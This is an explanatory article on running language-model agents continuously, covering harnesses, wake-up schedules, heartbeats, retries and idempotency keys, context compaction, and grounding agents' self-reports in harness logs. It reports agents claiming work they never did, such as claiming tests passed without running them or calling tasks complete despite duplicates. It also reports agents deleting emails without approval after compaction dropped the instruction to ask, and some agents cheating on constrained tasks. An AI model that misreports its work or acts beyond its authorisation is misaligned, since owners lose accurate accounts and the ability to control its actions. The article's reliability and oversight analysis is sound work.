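# Running language-model agents continuously: reliability, telemetry, and checking self-reports against logs

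## What a continuously running agent is, and what it can say about itself

A continuously running agent is a language model that ordinary software starts repeatedly, over days or weeks, to do work without a person prompting it each time. It may read mail or maintain a code repository. It keeps notes between tasks and reports to its owner what it did. By the autumn of 2026, such agents were consumer products. OpenAI introduced its Dots on September 29, shortly after Meta launched Muse, and Google has Gemini Spark. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes how all three keep working after the user closes the app or switches off the device. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that Anthropic's agent sends a morning briefing drawn from the user's inbox and calendar, and can check those accounts every few hours.

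The owner who reads such a briefing has not watched the agent work. How much they should trust the briefing depends on what information the agent had when writing it, which depends mostly on how the system is built.

### Model, harness and context window

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a learned function that takes a context, usually text, and returns an output. It cannot open a mailbox, and it carries nothing from one call to the next except what the next input contains. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, and it handles everything else. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what a harness controls, including what the model receives, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when the work stops. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, credits the spread of the recent shorthand "agent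 = model + harness" to a series that the engineer Trivedy wrote in early 2026 for LangChain, a maker of agent software.

The harness and the model work in a loop. The harness assembles an input from standing instructions, saved notes and whatever has just happened, and calls the model. If the model's output requests a tool (a function the harness offers, such as "search the mailbox" or "send this message"), the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool request, or when the harness enforces a limit on time or spending. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted agent service, the interface to every tool takes a name and an input and returns a string of text. When an agent handles mail, the model therefore has no direct contact with the mail server, and the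 returned string is the only information the model has about the outcome of its request.

It has that string only while the string stays in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at one call. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness in terms of this limit, as a system that gives the model, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This gets hard over weeks of operation. Even a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) fills up, as Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents*, and performance degrades well before it is full. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older text in the window with a shorter summary. Anthropic notes that it is difficult to know which details later steps will need, and that the compacted messages are recoverable only if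 something has stored them elsewhere. If a summary leaves out whether a reply was sent at 02:00, the model can still write a fluent sentence about that reply at 07:00 without having that information.

### Existing continuously, computing intermittently

An always-on agent seems to the user to run continuously, but Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that it is asleep most of the time. It wakes when an event arrives or a timer fires, does its task, saves some information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each wake-up, from trigger to finish, a run; it is also called a cycle. The model computes nothing between cycles.

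*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, treats persistence as what makes a series of short computations one agent. The agent must keep its identity across restarts, own durable state that it can change, and use that state in later action. An agent that wakes once a day can meet these conditions, but a process that runs all year cannot if it wipes its state between requests. Where the retained state has real consequences, the survey also calls for "temporal accountability", which means that a later reader should be able to reconstruct what information the agent held at a given moment and why it took each action. Ding and colleagues say that current systems often don't make this possible.

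Osmani separates three things that discussions of "long-running" agents tend to conflate: lasting identity, long chains of dependent reasoning, and processes that run for hours at a stretch. A mail agent that wakes for a minute every half hour has a lasting identity but may need very little of the other two.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, gives the agent a turn every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login, according to *Heartbeat*, its documentation page on scheduled wake-ups. OpenClaw skips a turn outside the owner's chosen hours or when no task on the agent's checklist is due, and postpones it while other scheduled work is running. It makes no model call when it skips a turn, so the schedule is weak evidence of what ran.

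OpenClaw calls the wake-up a "heartbeat", a term engineers already used for a signal that a system sends at expected intervals, so that its absence raises an alarm. OpenClaw's heartbeat sets the agent to work, while the older kind only shows that a system is still running.

Even agents that seem to act on impulse have triggers. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examined the source code of agentic companions, software that some users experience as an autonomous other, and found timers, cron jobs (tasks that a computer runs at set times) and stored prompts that the harness feeds to the model later. In a project named pulse, a timer that resets with activity determines when the model is next prompted, and the model then chooses between exploration, creation, outreach and rest.

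### The mail assistant

Consider an invented assistant built along these lines. It wakes every 30 minutes, reads new mail, sends routine replies and reports to its owner at 07:00. From 23:00 to 06:30 it has 16 scheduled cycles, one on every hour and half-hour with both ends included. This morning it writes:

> "I checked your mail all night, read all 40 messages and sent 5 replies."

Researchers have tried a similar set-up. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents around the clock on separate virtual machines. Most of the agents were built to be provoked, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents had their own mail accounts, answered routine messages and passed doubtful ones to a human. The framework woke them every 30 minutes by default and also allowed timed jobs, such as a morning briefing at 7 AM. The scheduled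 tasks often failed to run, and people ended up typing requests like "check email" by hand. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. The software was new and partly broken, and an upgrade during the study fixed some of the faults, so the paper is good evidence that these failures happen but not of how often.

If each of the invented assistant's sixteen cycles takes about a minute, it computes for about sixteen minutes in seven and a half hours. "All night" may still be a fair description, just as a nurse who looks in on a patient every half hour can be said to check on the patient all night. It would be a poor description if half of the cycles never ran.

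A new call to the model writes the 07:00 report from whatever text the harness supplies. OpenClaw has a setting that starts a fresh session, with no conversation history, at every wake-up. With that setting on, the model would receive only the notes left by earlier cycles. With it off, the model receives the full history until compaction shortens it.

### The plan, the log and the report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records from each of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The stated plan is what the agent says it will do, in prose or in a task list. The executed log is the sequence of tool calls it made, each with its target. The self-report is its closing message to the user. For the mail assistant, the plan might be a line from 23:00 such as "I'll go through the unread mail and answer the routine messages."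 The log would list each mailbox query and each message sent, with times. The self-report is the sentence about the 40 messages.

The model writes both its plan and its report by the same process that picks its actions, and either can be wrong, as any generated text can. A plan is an especially poor substitute for a record of what happened. In the sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover a plan, the agents abandoned on average 27.7% of the steps they had stated. Departing from the plan did not predict whether a developer later had to change the agent's code, so it was not a sign of trouble.

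The harness writes the log as it carries out tool calls. It needs the tool's name and input to make each call, and the result passes through it before reaching the model, so it can record all three. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness appends each event to a session log that is stored outside the context window and survives a harness crash. The log is "not narrated" only in the sense that the model doesn't word the entries and can't drop one because the episode has fallen out of its context. The log can still be wrong or incomplete, because the harness may have bugs or a tool may return "ok" for a message that bounces a minute later.

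The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied kept append-only "daily logs" among their memory files, but these were not logs in this sense, because the agents wrote them and could modify them. Even a proper log contains the model's prose, because the input to a tool call is text that the model wrote. For example, an entry may show that the assistant sent a client the words "I have read your contract," but a reader has to check other entries to find out whether anything opened the contract.

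### What grounds a self-report

Agents make different kinds of statements about themselves, and logs are much more useful for checking some than others. Some statements are about what the agent did, such as "I sent the reply." Others are about its operating condition, such as "I have been running for six hours," or its inner states, such as "I am confident."

A self-report is *grounded* when it follows from a record that the model did not write and that covers the matter reported. The record must do more than fit the report. For example, a record that a cycle ran at 02:00 doesn't establish that the agent sent a reply then, because many cycles send nothing. The agent's own notes don't count, however conscientious, because the model wrote them. A log that begins too late or omits the tool in question doesn't count either, because it doesn't cover the matter reported.

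An agent's statement "I sent the reply" is grounded if the log contains a call to the mail tool with the reply's recipient and text, followed by the server's acceptance. The same evidence does not ground "She has received it." If the log covers the whole period and shows that the agent saved a draft and never sent it, "I sent the reply" is an *overclaim*, a report of work that the agent's own log contradicts. If the harness lost the night's entries in a crash, the reply may still have gone out, in which case the statement is true but ungrounded. Because grounding depends on support from the record, a statement can also be grounded but false when the record is mistaken.

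Statements about work can be sorted further by the evidence they need. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted about 20,000 claims from their coding agents' reports and classed 62.7% as claims of action, 32.0% as claims of outcome and 5.3% as claims that the agent had not done something. An action claim needs a matching log entry, such as the single command they found for "Posted PR review comment on PR #22". A claim of non-action ("I did not touch the archive") rests on the absence of entries, so it is only as reliable as the log is complete. An outcome claim needs an entry for whatever verified the outcome. One agent reported that all tests passed, which may have been true, but its log contained file reads and text searches over the test files and no run of the tests.

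A model has no clock of its own, so an agent needs timestamps from the harness to support the statement "I have been running for six hours." If the harness records the start of every cycle, the log can show that the agent's first cycle of the night began six hours ago and the later ones followed on schedule. Those entries support the statement if "running" means starting cycles on schedule, but contradict it if "running" means computing for the full six hours. If the harness restarted at 03:00 and kept only the log since then, the log doesn't cover the whole period and can't support the statement in either sense.

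"I am confident" cannot be grounded under this definition, because a harness records calls and results, and confidence is neither. People who work with agents run into the same problem in their own writing. Shapira and colleagues warn that when they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean its observable behaviour and its self-reports and make no claim about inner experience. Anthropic's engineers wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 "sensed" its context limit approaching, when they had seen it wrap up its tasks too early. A record of behaviour can ground a statement about behaviour. Suppose the harness counts the messages that the assistant marked as routine and how often the owner disagreed. "You agreed with 47 of my last 50 decisions" could then be grounded, and for most purposes the owner would find it more useful than "I am confident". The statement about confidence may even be true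 in some sense, but the log still couldn't be used to check it.

The assistant's sentence from this morning mixes several of these claims. "Sent 5 replies" is the simplest, a count of send calls that the server accepted. "Checked your mail all night" needs evidence of the cycles that actually ran, and the timetable of 16 cycles is not enough. "Read all 40 messages" is harder to support. "Read" might mean that the assistant fetched the full text of each message or only its subject line. "All" is also a claim about the mailbox, because it implies that no other messages came in. A log that listed only the messages the assistant opened could support the number but not "all".

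## Starting, supervising and restarting the agent

Each cycle of the mail assistant has five steps. A trigger starts it, the harness loads the saved state, the model and its tools act, the harness saves what happened, and the agent sleeps until the next trigger. Any of these steps can fail, and a fix that works for one step can cause harm at another. Restarting a crashed program is usually right, but if it crashed just after submitting a reply to the mail server, the restart may send the reply again.

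### From trigger to sleep

If an agent schedules its own wake-ups and a cycle crashes before scheduling the next one, nothing starts another cycle. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment that replays weeks of events to long-lived agents, compares three ways of waking them. The agent can call a sleep tool with a chosen wake-up time, write a small program that watches for events, or rely on a cron schedule. In the cron version, the agent can add wake-ups but cannot edit the baseline schedule, so a bad cycle can't cancel the next one.

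*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes Hive, a system of coding agents whose builders moved scheduling out of the agents. The builders' earlier agents ran their own loops, and some stopped silently or got stuck waiting for input. In production, Hive uses systemd (the program that starts and restarts services on many Linux machines) to run a timer, and a separate supervisor decides when to wake each agent and what work to assign. The builders report that this ended the silent stops.

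A trigger can also be missed because the machine was off or restarting. On Cloudflare's commercial platform for hosting agents, timers held in a program's memory vanish when the platform shuts the program down, but schedules in the agent's database survive, according to the documentation page *Long-running agents*. The page's sample code also marks the daily job so that registering it again after a restart doesn't create a second copy. Otherwise, the mail assistant's owner might get two briefings at 07:00. As a backstop, the system in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) has a separate scheduler that checks the time since the last active session and reboots sessions that have stalled past their normal period. The mail assistant can make up for several missed cycles with one late cycle, because it reads whatever is still unread.

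An agent can't load its state if the saved files are damaged, and it can't continue its cycle if a password or access token has expired. Restarting won't renew a token, so a supervisor has to separate failures that may be temporary from those that need a person. *Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for agents that run for months in homes and factories, often on code that a model wrote. Its monitor restarts agents that are performing badly, but if an agent's code won't compile, it reports the problem to the user instead. Reporting the problem without restarting the agent also suits an expired credential.

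Acting can fail in more ways than any other part of the cycle because it depends on other people's services. A call that never returns would hold up the cycle indefinitely, so the harness needs a time limit on each call and another on the whole cycle. The mail assistant's cycles nearly always finish within 8 minutes, and a limit of 20 minutes would end a hung cycle before the next one is due.

When a call does return an error, the right response depends on the error. Abnormal, an email-security company whose agents perform tens of thousands of tasks a day, sets separate rules for different failures. A temporary error from a model provider may be safe to retry, a rate-limited request may need a longer delay, and an action that changes something outside the agent may need a safeguard against running twice. If evidence essential to the task is missing, the agent may have to withhold its result.

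Retries usually come at growing intervals, because sending a request every second doesn't help when a service is down for an hour, and each attempt may cost money. The Wactorz supervisor restarts only the crashed agent, with its saved state. After a run of crashes, it increases the delay before each restart to minutes and then to as much as an hour. It keeps retrying indefinitely because outages usually end, and if it stopped, the agent would stay down until somebody noticed.

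If the model provider is down, the harness can send the request to another provider or to a smaller model on the owner's machine. A fallback model may be good enough to sort mail but not to answer a client, so the mail assistant could keep sorting and saving drafts but send nothing until the main model is available again.

Retries and fallbacks also make a spending limit necessary. If a cycle crashes after its model call and restarts every minute, the owner is charged for that call every minute. A cap on each cycle stops a single runaway cycle, and a daily cap limits the total spent on repeated ones. A cap that halts the assistant takes it offline just as a crash would, so the system must alert the owner when it reaches the cap. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft standard for reporting the condition of agents, that rate limits and exhausted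 quotas show up as poor answers rather than as faults. Their draft defines both as states an agent can report.

A retry repeats less work if the system can resume from a single step instead of restarting the whole run. Abnormal's older infrastructure treated an entire agent run as one message in a queue, so a run that failed near its end started over and repeated every model call. That was acceptable while runs were short. The company then moved to Temporal, which records the result of every model request and tool call. After a crash, Temporal replays the record, supplies the stored results for the finished steps and resumes at the first unfinished one.

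The harness saves its state after acting. If it crashes after the mail server accepts a reply but before recording that reply, the next cycle will find no trace of it in the saved state and may answer the client again. The only thing that can go wrong with sleep is that it doesn't end.

### Being alive and making progress

A supervisor such as systemd restarts a program that has exited. A hung program hasn't exited, so many systems add heartbeats. Each Wactorz agent sends one every ten seconds, and Hive's health check kills and restarts agents that stall. A heartbeat proves little if it comes from a thread that does none of the work, because that thread can keep sending heartbeats while another waits for a reply that will never come. The draft by Gosmar and colleagues therefore distinguishes an "unreachable" agent, whose heartbeats have stopped, from a "stalled" one, which is alive but no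 longer making progress.

An agent can also keep running while doing the wrong thing. In a demonstration of Wactorz, a user asked for a counter that would divide by zero once it reached ten. The counter crashed as requested, and the system passed the code and the error message to a language model, which removed the division. The count continued without a reset, but the program no longer did what the user had asked. Kasnesis and colleagues list this among their system's limitations: "A repair restores liveness, not intent." They showed one run of one scenario and did not measure how often such repairs succeed.

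The timing of a heartbeat affects which failures the monitor can detect. Suppose the mail assistant's harness sends one at the start of every cycle, and the model provider goes down at 02:10. At 02:30 the timer fires, the harness starts and sends its heartbeat, the model call and its retries fail, and the harness exits. This repeats every half-hour until morning. The monitor receives every heartbeat on time, but the assistant answers no mail.

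An owner also cannot tell from a lack of messages whether an OpenClaw agent has stopped running. Shapira and colleagues explain that when an agent has nothing to report at a wake-up, it replies with a fixed code, and the framework discards the reply.

A completion heartbeat fixes this. The harness sends it only after the mailbox query returns, the model produces a usable answer, the server accepts any outgoing mail, and the harness saves the new state. The harness must check these steps itself, because the model's message that it has finished is only a self-report. A cycle that finds no new mail still counts as complete. But if the harness skips the model call on such cycles to save money, a model outage will go unnoticed until the next message arrives.

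The alarm time follows from the schedule. The assistant starts a cycle every 30 minutes, and 99 out of 100 cycles finish within 8 minutes. The longest normal gap between completions occurs when a very short cycle comes before a slow one. If one cycle finishes almost immediately at 02:00, and the next starts at 02:30 and takes 8 minutes, the gap is 38 minutes. Another 5 minutes of slack allow for a late timer or a slow network:

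30 + 8 + 5 = 43 minutes since the last completed cycle.

In the outage above, the last good cycle finished at 02:01, so the alarm goes off at 02:44, 34 minutes after the provider went down. False alarms should be rare. The gap between two completions is 30 minutes plus the difference between the two cycles' lengths, so a cycle has to run more than 13 minutes longer than the one before it to trigger the alarm. At 48 cycles a day, a cycle takes longer than 8 minutes about once every two days, but that alone isn't enough.

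*HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, waits for two consecutive missed heartbeats before it marks an agent as unresponsive. With the same tolerance, the mail assistant's alarm time would be 73 minutes. This would reduce false alarms, but the owner would learn of a real outage half an hour later. The alarm has to run on a different machine from the assistant, since otherwise a machine failure would stop both.

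### The instrument that lost 51 hours

*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026) describes a long-running job that had no such supervision. The paper's instrument, Pupavision, photographs vials of fruit flies to time when larvae become pupae. Biologists otherwise record this by visiting the incubator every few hours, day and night. The instrument consists of a camera and a single-board computer, and its parts cost roughly $45 to $75. A coding agent runs on the board and uses a model in the cloud.

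During development, a simple, unsupervised loop took the pictures by pulling frames from the instrument's live video service. Work on an unrelated dashboard stopped that service. Nothing restarted the pictures, and the series lost 51 hours before anyone noticed. At the instrument's later rate of one picture every ten minutes, that would be about 306 pictures. The loss happened because capture depended on a service it didn't need and no alarm went off when the pictures stopped, not because the model made a reasoning error.

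The builders then moved image capture into its own service, a small program that reads the camera directly and runs without an agent, model or internet connection. systemd restarts it after a crash. They also added a check for stalls and an outside service that messages the researcher's phone if the board stops checking in regularly. The agent does the work that benefits from judgement. Once a day it checks the age of the newest picture, the disk space and any failed services, and it repairs what it can.

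A later run began on 5 June 2026 and lasted 26 days. It stored about 3,580 pictures, roughly 96% of the number expected from taking one every ten minutes over 26 full days. The agent was logged out for eleven of those days, and capture continued. This is good evidence that the separation works when the agent is absent. It doesn't show that the agent improves reliability, because Sadler and colleagues did not compare the instrument with one that had no agent. The agent also still had enough access to the board to interrupt capture by mistake.

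A similar division works for a mail assistant. Ordinary code can fetch new messages, store them with their arrival times and send the completion heartbeat. If the model is unavailable all night, the owner still has a complete list of what arrived.

### Retrying when the outcome is unknown

The assistant asks the mail server to send a reply to a client, and the request times out. The server may never have received the request, it may have sent the mail but the confirmation was lost, or the request may still be in a queue and go out in a few minutes. The harness receives the same timeout in each case. If it retries without checking what happened to the first request, the client may get the reply twice, and if it gives up, the client may get nothing.

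One remedy is *reconciliation*, checking the affected system before deciding whether to repeat the action. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built it into a software layer around the agent's tools. After an ambiguous response, the layer waits, then runs a read-only check. It reports success if the action took effect and repeats the action if it did not. If the check is inconclusive, the layer waits and checks again, up to a limit.

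The method was tested in a simulator on two office tasks, one of which included sending a new customer exactly one welcome message. On that task, at the highest rate of injected faults, unwanted repeats fell from 72% of runs to 20%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline agent was told to retry without checking. Each combination of task, fault level and method also had only 25 runs. In a separate run, an agent that checked but never retried produced fewer duplicates (about 20%) than one that checked and then retried (about 28%).

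*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking whether an email was sent before resending it cannot always prevent duplicates. Suppose the mail server either never received the request or has it in a queue and will send the email in an hour. Until then, the Sent folder looks the same in both cases. An assistant that always gets the reply out within ten minutes must resend it within that time in the first case. It has the same information in the second case, so it resends there too, and the original goes out an hour later. Waiting prevents the duplicate only if the assistant knows the longest possible delay and checks after it has passed.

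Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated episodes. When a request had succeeded and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in just 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. When the request had not yet gone through, the same models produced a duplicate in 56% of episodes. The simulated mail service's Sent folder lagged by two minutes, as the tool's description stated. Agents that waited typically counted the two minutes from the error, which was too early if the original email had not yet gone out. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate.

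An *idempotency key* lets the harness resend a request safely without finding out what happened to the first one. The client attaches a unique label to its request, and the server keeps a list of the labels it has already handled. If the same label arrives again, the server returns the original result and does nothing else. When Li changed the simulated services so that every such write accepted a key, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 repeated requests that reused the original key while the first was still in flight caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry, in one case by adding "retry1" to the end.

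The key therefore has to belong to the intended action and stay fixed. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a rounded timestamp. That works while the harness keeps the key. If the harness recomputes it after a restart, though, the model may have worded the reply slightly differently, which would produce a new key. The mail assistant's harness should create one key for "the reply to this message" and save it before the first attempt.

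Some services, including the mail service in Li's simulation, do not accept keys. In that case the assistant can check the Sent folder, leave the reply marked as uncertain and ask its owner in the morning. It should avoid hidden retries, which many software libraries make automatically when a request fails. When Li imitated this behaviour, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The model never received the error, so it had no chance to check. The owner would probably not have found out either, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

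Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls a tool callable if the agent can form a valid request, and operable only if the agent can also work out what to do next when something goes wrong. A tool is not operable when two histories look identical to the agent but no single next action is safe in both. A better interface can make the histories distinguishable, as a check of the Sent folder sometimes does, or make one action safe in both, as an idempotency key does. If the interface does neither, a stronger model can make better guesses but still can't know which action is safe.

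To test how much the interface matters, Wang ran matched pairs of trials in which the task, the starting state, the injected failure and the model stayed the same and only the tool interface changed. Three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) worked through six kinds of task, which produced 2,385 rows of results. Five of the seven main comparisons concern recovery and safe action:

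| What the better interface offered | Injected failure | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming an interrupted call | Temporary interruption | Recovery up 100 (100 to 100) | 72 |
| State stored outside the running program | Loss of the program's memory | Recovery up 100 (100 to 100) | 72 |
| Protection against repeated actions | Response lost after the action took effect | Duplicates down 56.9 (37.5 to 76.4) | 72 |
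| Checks on data version and permission | Outdated data or changed permission | Unsafe actions down 50.0 (30.6 to 68.1) | 72 |
| Verification of the result | False report of success or failure | Wrong final claims down 27.8 (18.1 to 37.5) | 144 |

The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because Wang removed the only feature that could rescue the task and then caused the failure it was designed to handle. They do show that none of the three models could improvise a substitute. The figures for duplicates are more informative, because a cautious model could have avoided some duplicates unaided, and the benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol. Verification reduced wrong final claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but did not reduce them for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already reporting more conservatively.

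Wang repeated the safety tests on a real database, SQLite. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and three unsafe actions, while the better ones produced none. Every failure in the experiments was deliberate, so the results measure how much a feature helps when a failure occurs, not how often a mail assistant would encounter one.

### A deployment of 115 days

Controlled experiments last minutes, so they don't show what supervision involves over months. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes an OpenClaw installation that Alzahrani, a physician and researcher in Saudi Arabia, used from 31 January to 25 May 2026. It drafted manuscripts, prepared teaching material, wrote software and monitored systems. Alzahrani gave it instructions over Discord, a chat service. The system also included files, outside services, 17 configured agent roles and scheduled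 jobs. The paper doesn't list the scheduled jobs or report how many ran on time, so it can't show how reliably the agent started on schedule.

The recovered records begin on 2 February and show activity on 96 of the 115 days. They don't show whether the agent was idle or broken on the other days, or whether data from those days is missing. Alzahrani estimates 579.7 hours of active time by adding up the gaps between consecutive events, counting at most 30 minutes for any gap. Raising that cap to 60 minutes gives 674.1 hours. This method would badly overstate the work of an agent that wakes every half hour. It would count all seven and a half hours of the mail assistant's night as active, although the assistant computed for about sixteen minutes.

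The installation ran on a rented server with four virtual processors and 7.8 GiB of memory. Direct spending was about US$1,961, or some $17 a day, according to preliminary records that Alzahrani had not yet checked against invoices. The detailed records for 1 to 25 May show 74 million tokens, of which 82.9% were cache reads, meaning text that the provider had already processed and could reuse. Alzahrani warns against calculating a bill from these token counts.

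Governance, meaning the rules on what the agents could do and the corrections when they did it badly, grew with use. A keyword search of the system's memory files found 889 entries about failures, checks, corrections or new rules. The failures included duplicate messages, wrong citations and broken software releases. The rules that followed included a checklist for actions outside the system and instructions for handling passwords. The paper converts the total to 9.26 entries per day with recorded activity, but its appendix advises against using this as a rate until someone has sorted the entries by type. The total counts a routine test that passed the same as a message sent twice. The entries also come from notes that the user and the agents wrote, so errors that neither noticed would not appear.

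Alzahrani acknowledges being the system's designer, user, analyst and beneficiary. The study had no comparison period and no independent reader of the entries, and it did not systematically count abandoned work. It is useful as an inventory of what one person's installation accumulated in four months, but not as evidence that the agents saved time. The installation also had a gap that directly affects restarting. Its 5.4 GB backup had a checksum to detect damage, but Alzahrani could not verify that a copy existed at any other site or that anyone had ever tried to restore it.

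## Preserving memory and unfinished work

An agent can lose information when its context window fills up and the harness replaces older text with a summary, or when the program running it ends because of a crash, a restart or a routine update. Either can happen even when nothing has gone wrong. They destroy different information, so a precaution against one may not protect against the other.

After a compaction, the program is still running and its files are intact. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session. Restarting the program erases whatever it held only in memory. Many agents run in containers, packages of a program and its files that a platform such as Docker can start, stop and replace. Restarting a container keeps its files, but an update usually replaces the container, and files written inside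 it are lost unless they are on a volume, a storage area that the platform keeps separately.

| Where the information is | After compaction | After a restart | After the container is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Only what the summary keeps | Lost unless the harness saved it | Lost unless the harness saved it outside the container |
| The program's memory | Survives | Lost | Lost |
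| Files inside the container | Survive | Survive | Lost |
| A volume or an outside database | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Information saved on disk must be loaded back into the model's input before the agent can use it. A checkpoint lets the harness resume at a particular step, such as "reply written but not yet submitted." A task file lists what is finished, pending or waiting for a person, and the agent reads it at the start of each cycle. Version control, such as Git, keeps earlier versions of those files, so a person can see when a note changed and restore the old one, though it can't undo outside actions such as sending an email. A memory store holds notes from many sessions, but it helps only if a search finds the right one.

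Compaction preserves the gist, but Ding and colleagues point out that condensing stored material can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs. The idempotency key for an unconfirmed reply is one such identifier, so it belongs in a checkpoint rather than a summary.

### Agents in disposable containers

*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) studied how often saved state survives in 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a framework whose "checkpointer" component saves an agent's progress. LangGraph's documentation describes what agents need, and the container platforms' documentation describes what happens to containers, but neither covers the two together.

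LangGraph's production server allows running work up to 180 seconds to finish after a stop signal, but Docker by default kills the program after 10 seconds. Whoever deploys the agent must therefore set a stop period long enough for the work to finish, an obligation that Mastouri and colleagues call an operational contract. They had Claude Opus 5.5 extract pairs of conflicting statements, and a script checked every quotation against the documentation. Two of the researchers reviewed the 45 candidates, kept 34 and merged them into 14 contracts.

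Of the 433 systems, 265 needed to keep state between requests. A restart would lose that state in 99 of them (37.4%), and replacing the container would lose it in 110 (41.5%). Most of the systems that would lose state on restart had no persistent store, but some ran a database and still kept the agent's state in memory.

Some agents pause until a person approves the next action. Of 56 such systems that the researchers could assess, 23 would lose the paused run on restart. If the mail assistant had this fault, a restart at 03:00 would discard the reply it was holding for its owner's approval. Of 61 systems that worked in the background, 54 had no way to resume an interrupted run. In 28 of those 54, the saved state would survive, but nothing would use it to continue the run. All eight assessable deployments of the production server kept Docker's default of waiting 10 seconds after telling a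 container to stop before killing it.

These figures come from reading code and configuration files. To test the readings, the researchers ran 12 of the systems and caused the restarts, kills and replacements themselves. Of 16 predicted failures, 14 occurred, and the systems predicted to cope did so in all seven conclusive tests. Both wrong predictions were about one system, whose ready-made image contained safeguards that weren't visible in its repository. The readings therefore seem reliable, at least for public Python projects with ten or more stars on GitHub. Commercial deployments may do better or worse.

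When LangGraph's server resumed an interrupted run, it repeated the interrupted step, including the model call. Agents that use checkpoints therefore still need idempotency keys.

Mastouri and colleagues also collected 122 repairs from 63 repositories and judged from the changes that 80 (66%) fully solved the problem. Repairs to saved state were complete most often, in 32 of 39 cases. Developers typically replaced an in-memory checkpointer with one that writes to durable storage, or moved the database onto a volume. Repairs to shutdown were complete least often. In 11 of 13 cases, developers added code to finish work in progress in an orderly way but left the 10-second limit in place. For interrupted runs, 11 of 23 repairs were partial, and eight of those reported the interruption without resuming the work.

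### What compaction leaves out

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted that she had told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on that incident. They asked an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

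In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary dropped the instruction to get approval in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the instruction survived. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so keeping the rule in the text helps but isn't enough. A delete tool that requires the owner's approval would have prevented all the unapproved deletions, whatever the summary contained.

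Wang and colleagues then planted other rules in long histories and found that the compaction methods kept only 17% of them on average. The test was hard because most of the models were small, some histories were stitched together from separate conversations, and the rule usually appeared only once, at the start.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a milder result in real coding sessions, where summaries kept 81% of the user's constraints. Summaries dropped descriptions of what to build 6% of the time, but they dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, such as "Don't delete anything without asking", about 36% of the time.

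Repeated compaction makes this worse. Salle and colleagues had stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rebuild a program under three rules, such as not copying its source or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth about two and the thirtieth 2.65, although the models had explicit instructions to keep constraints in their summaries. Each summary is based on the previous one, so an omitted rule doesn't return. Models differed greatly, with Opus 4.6 omitting half a rule on average and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

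The problem hardly showed in task scores. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores were about the same whether the harness compacted the context early or late, because the agent could re-read its own files to see how far it had got. The rules weren't in any file, so the agent couldn't re-read them. Some agents did cheat, but they began before the first compaction, so the experiment doesn't show that losing the rules caused the cheating.

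Wang and colleagues tested a method that rewrites nothing and keeps only the last five turns. It lost practically every rule planted at the start. This result counts against the suggestion in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that rules disappear because compaction rewrites text, not because it shortens it. The paper cites an experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them. But as Salle and colleagues note, both methods left the original task prompt in the context, so neither could lose the rules in that prompt.

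Keeping the rules out of the compacted text is safer. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any standing rule into a separate list and append the list after every compaction. This kept more than 90% of the rules. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and gave the agent its location, but no model's score improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell on one benchmark.

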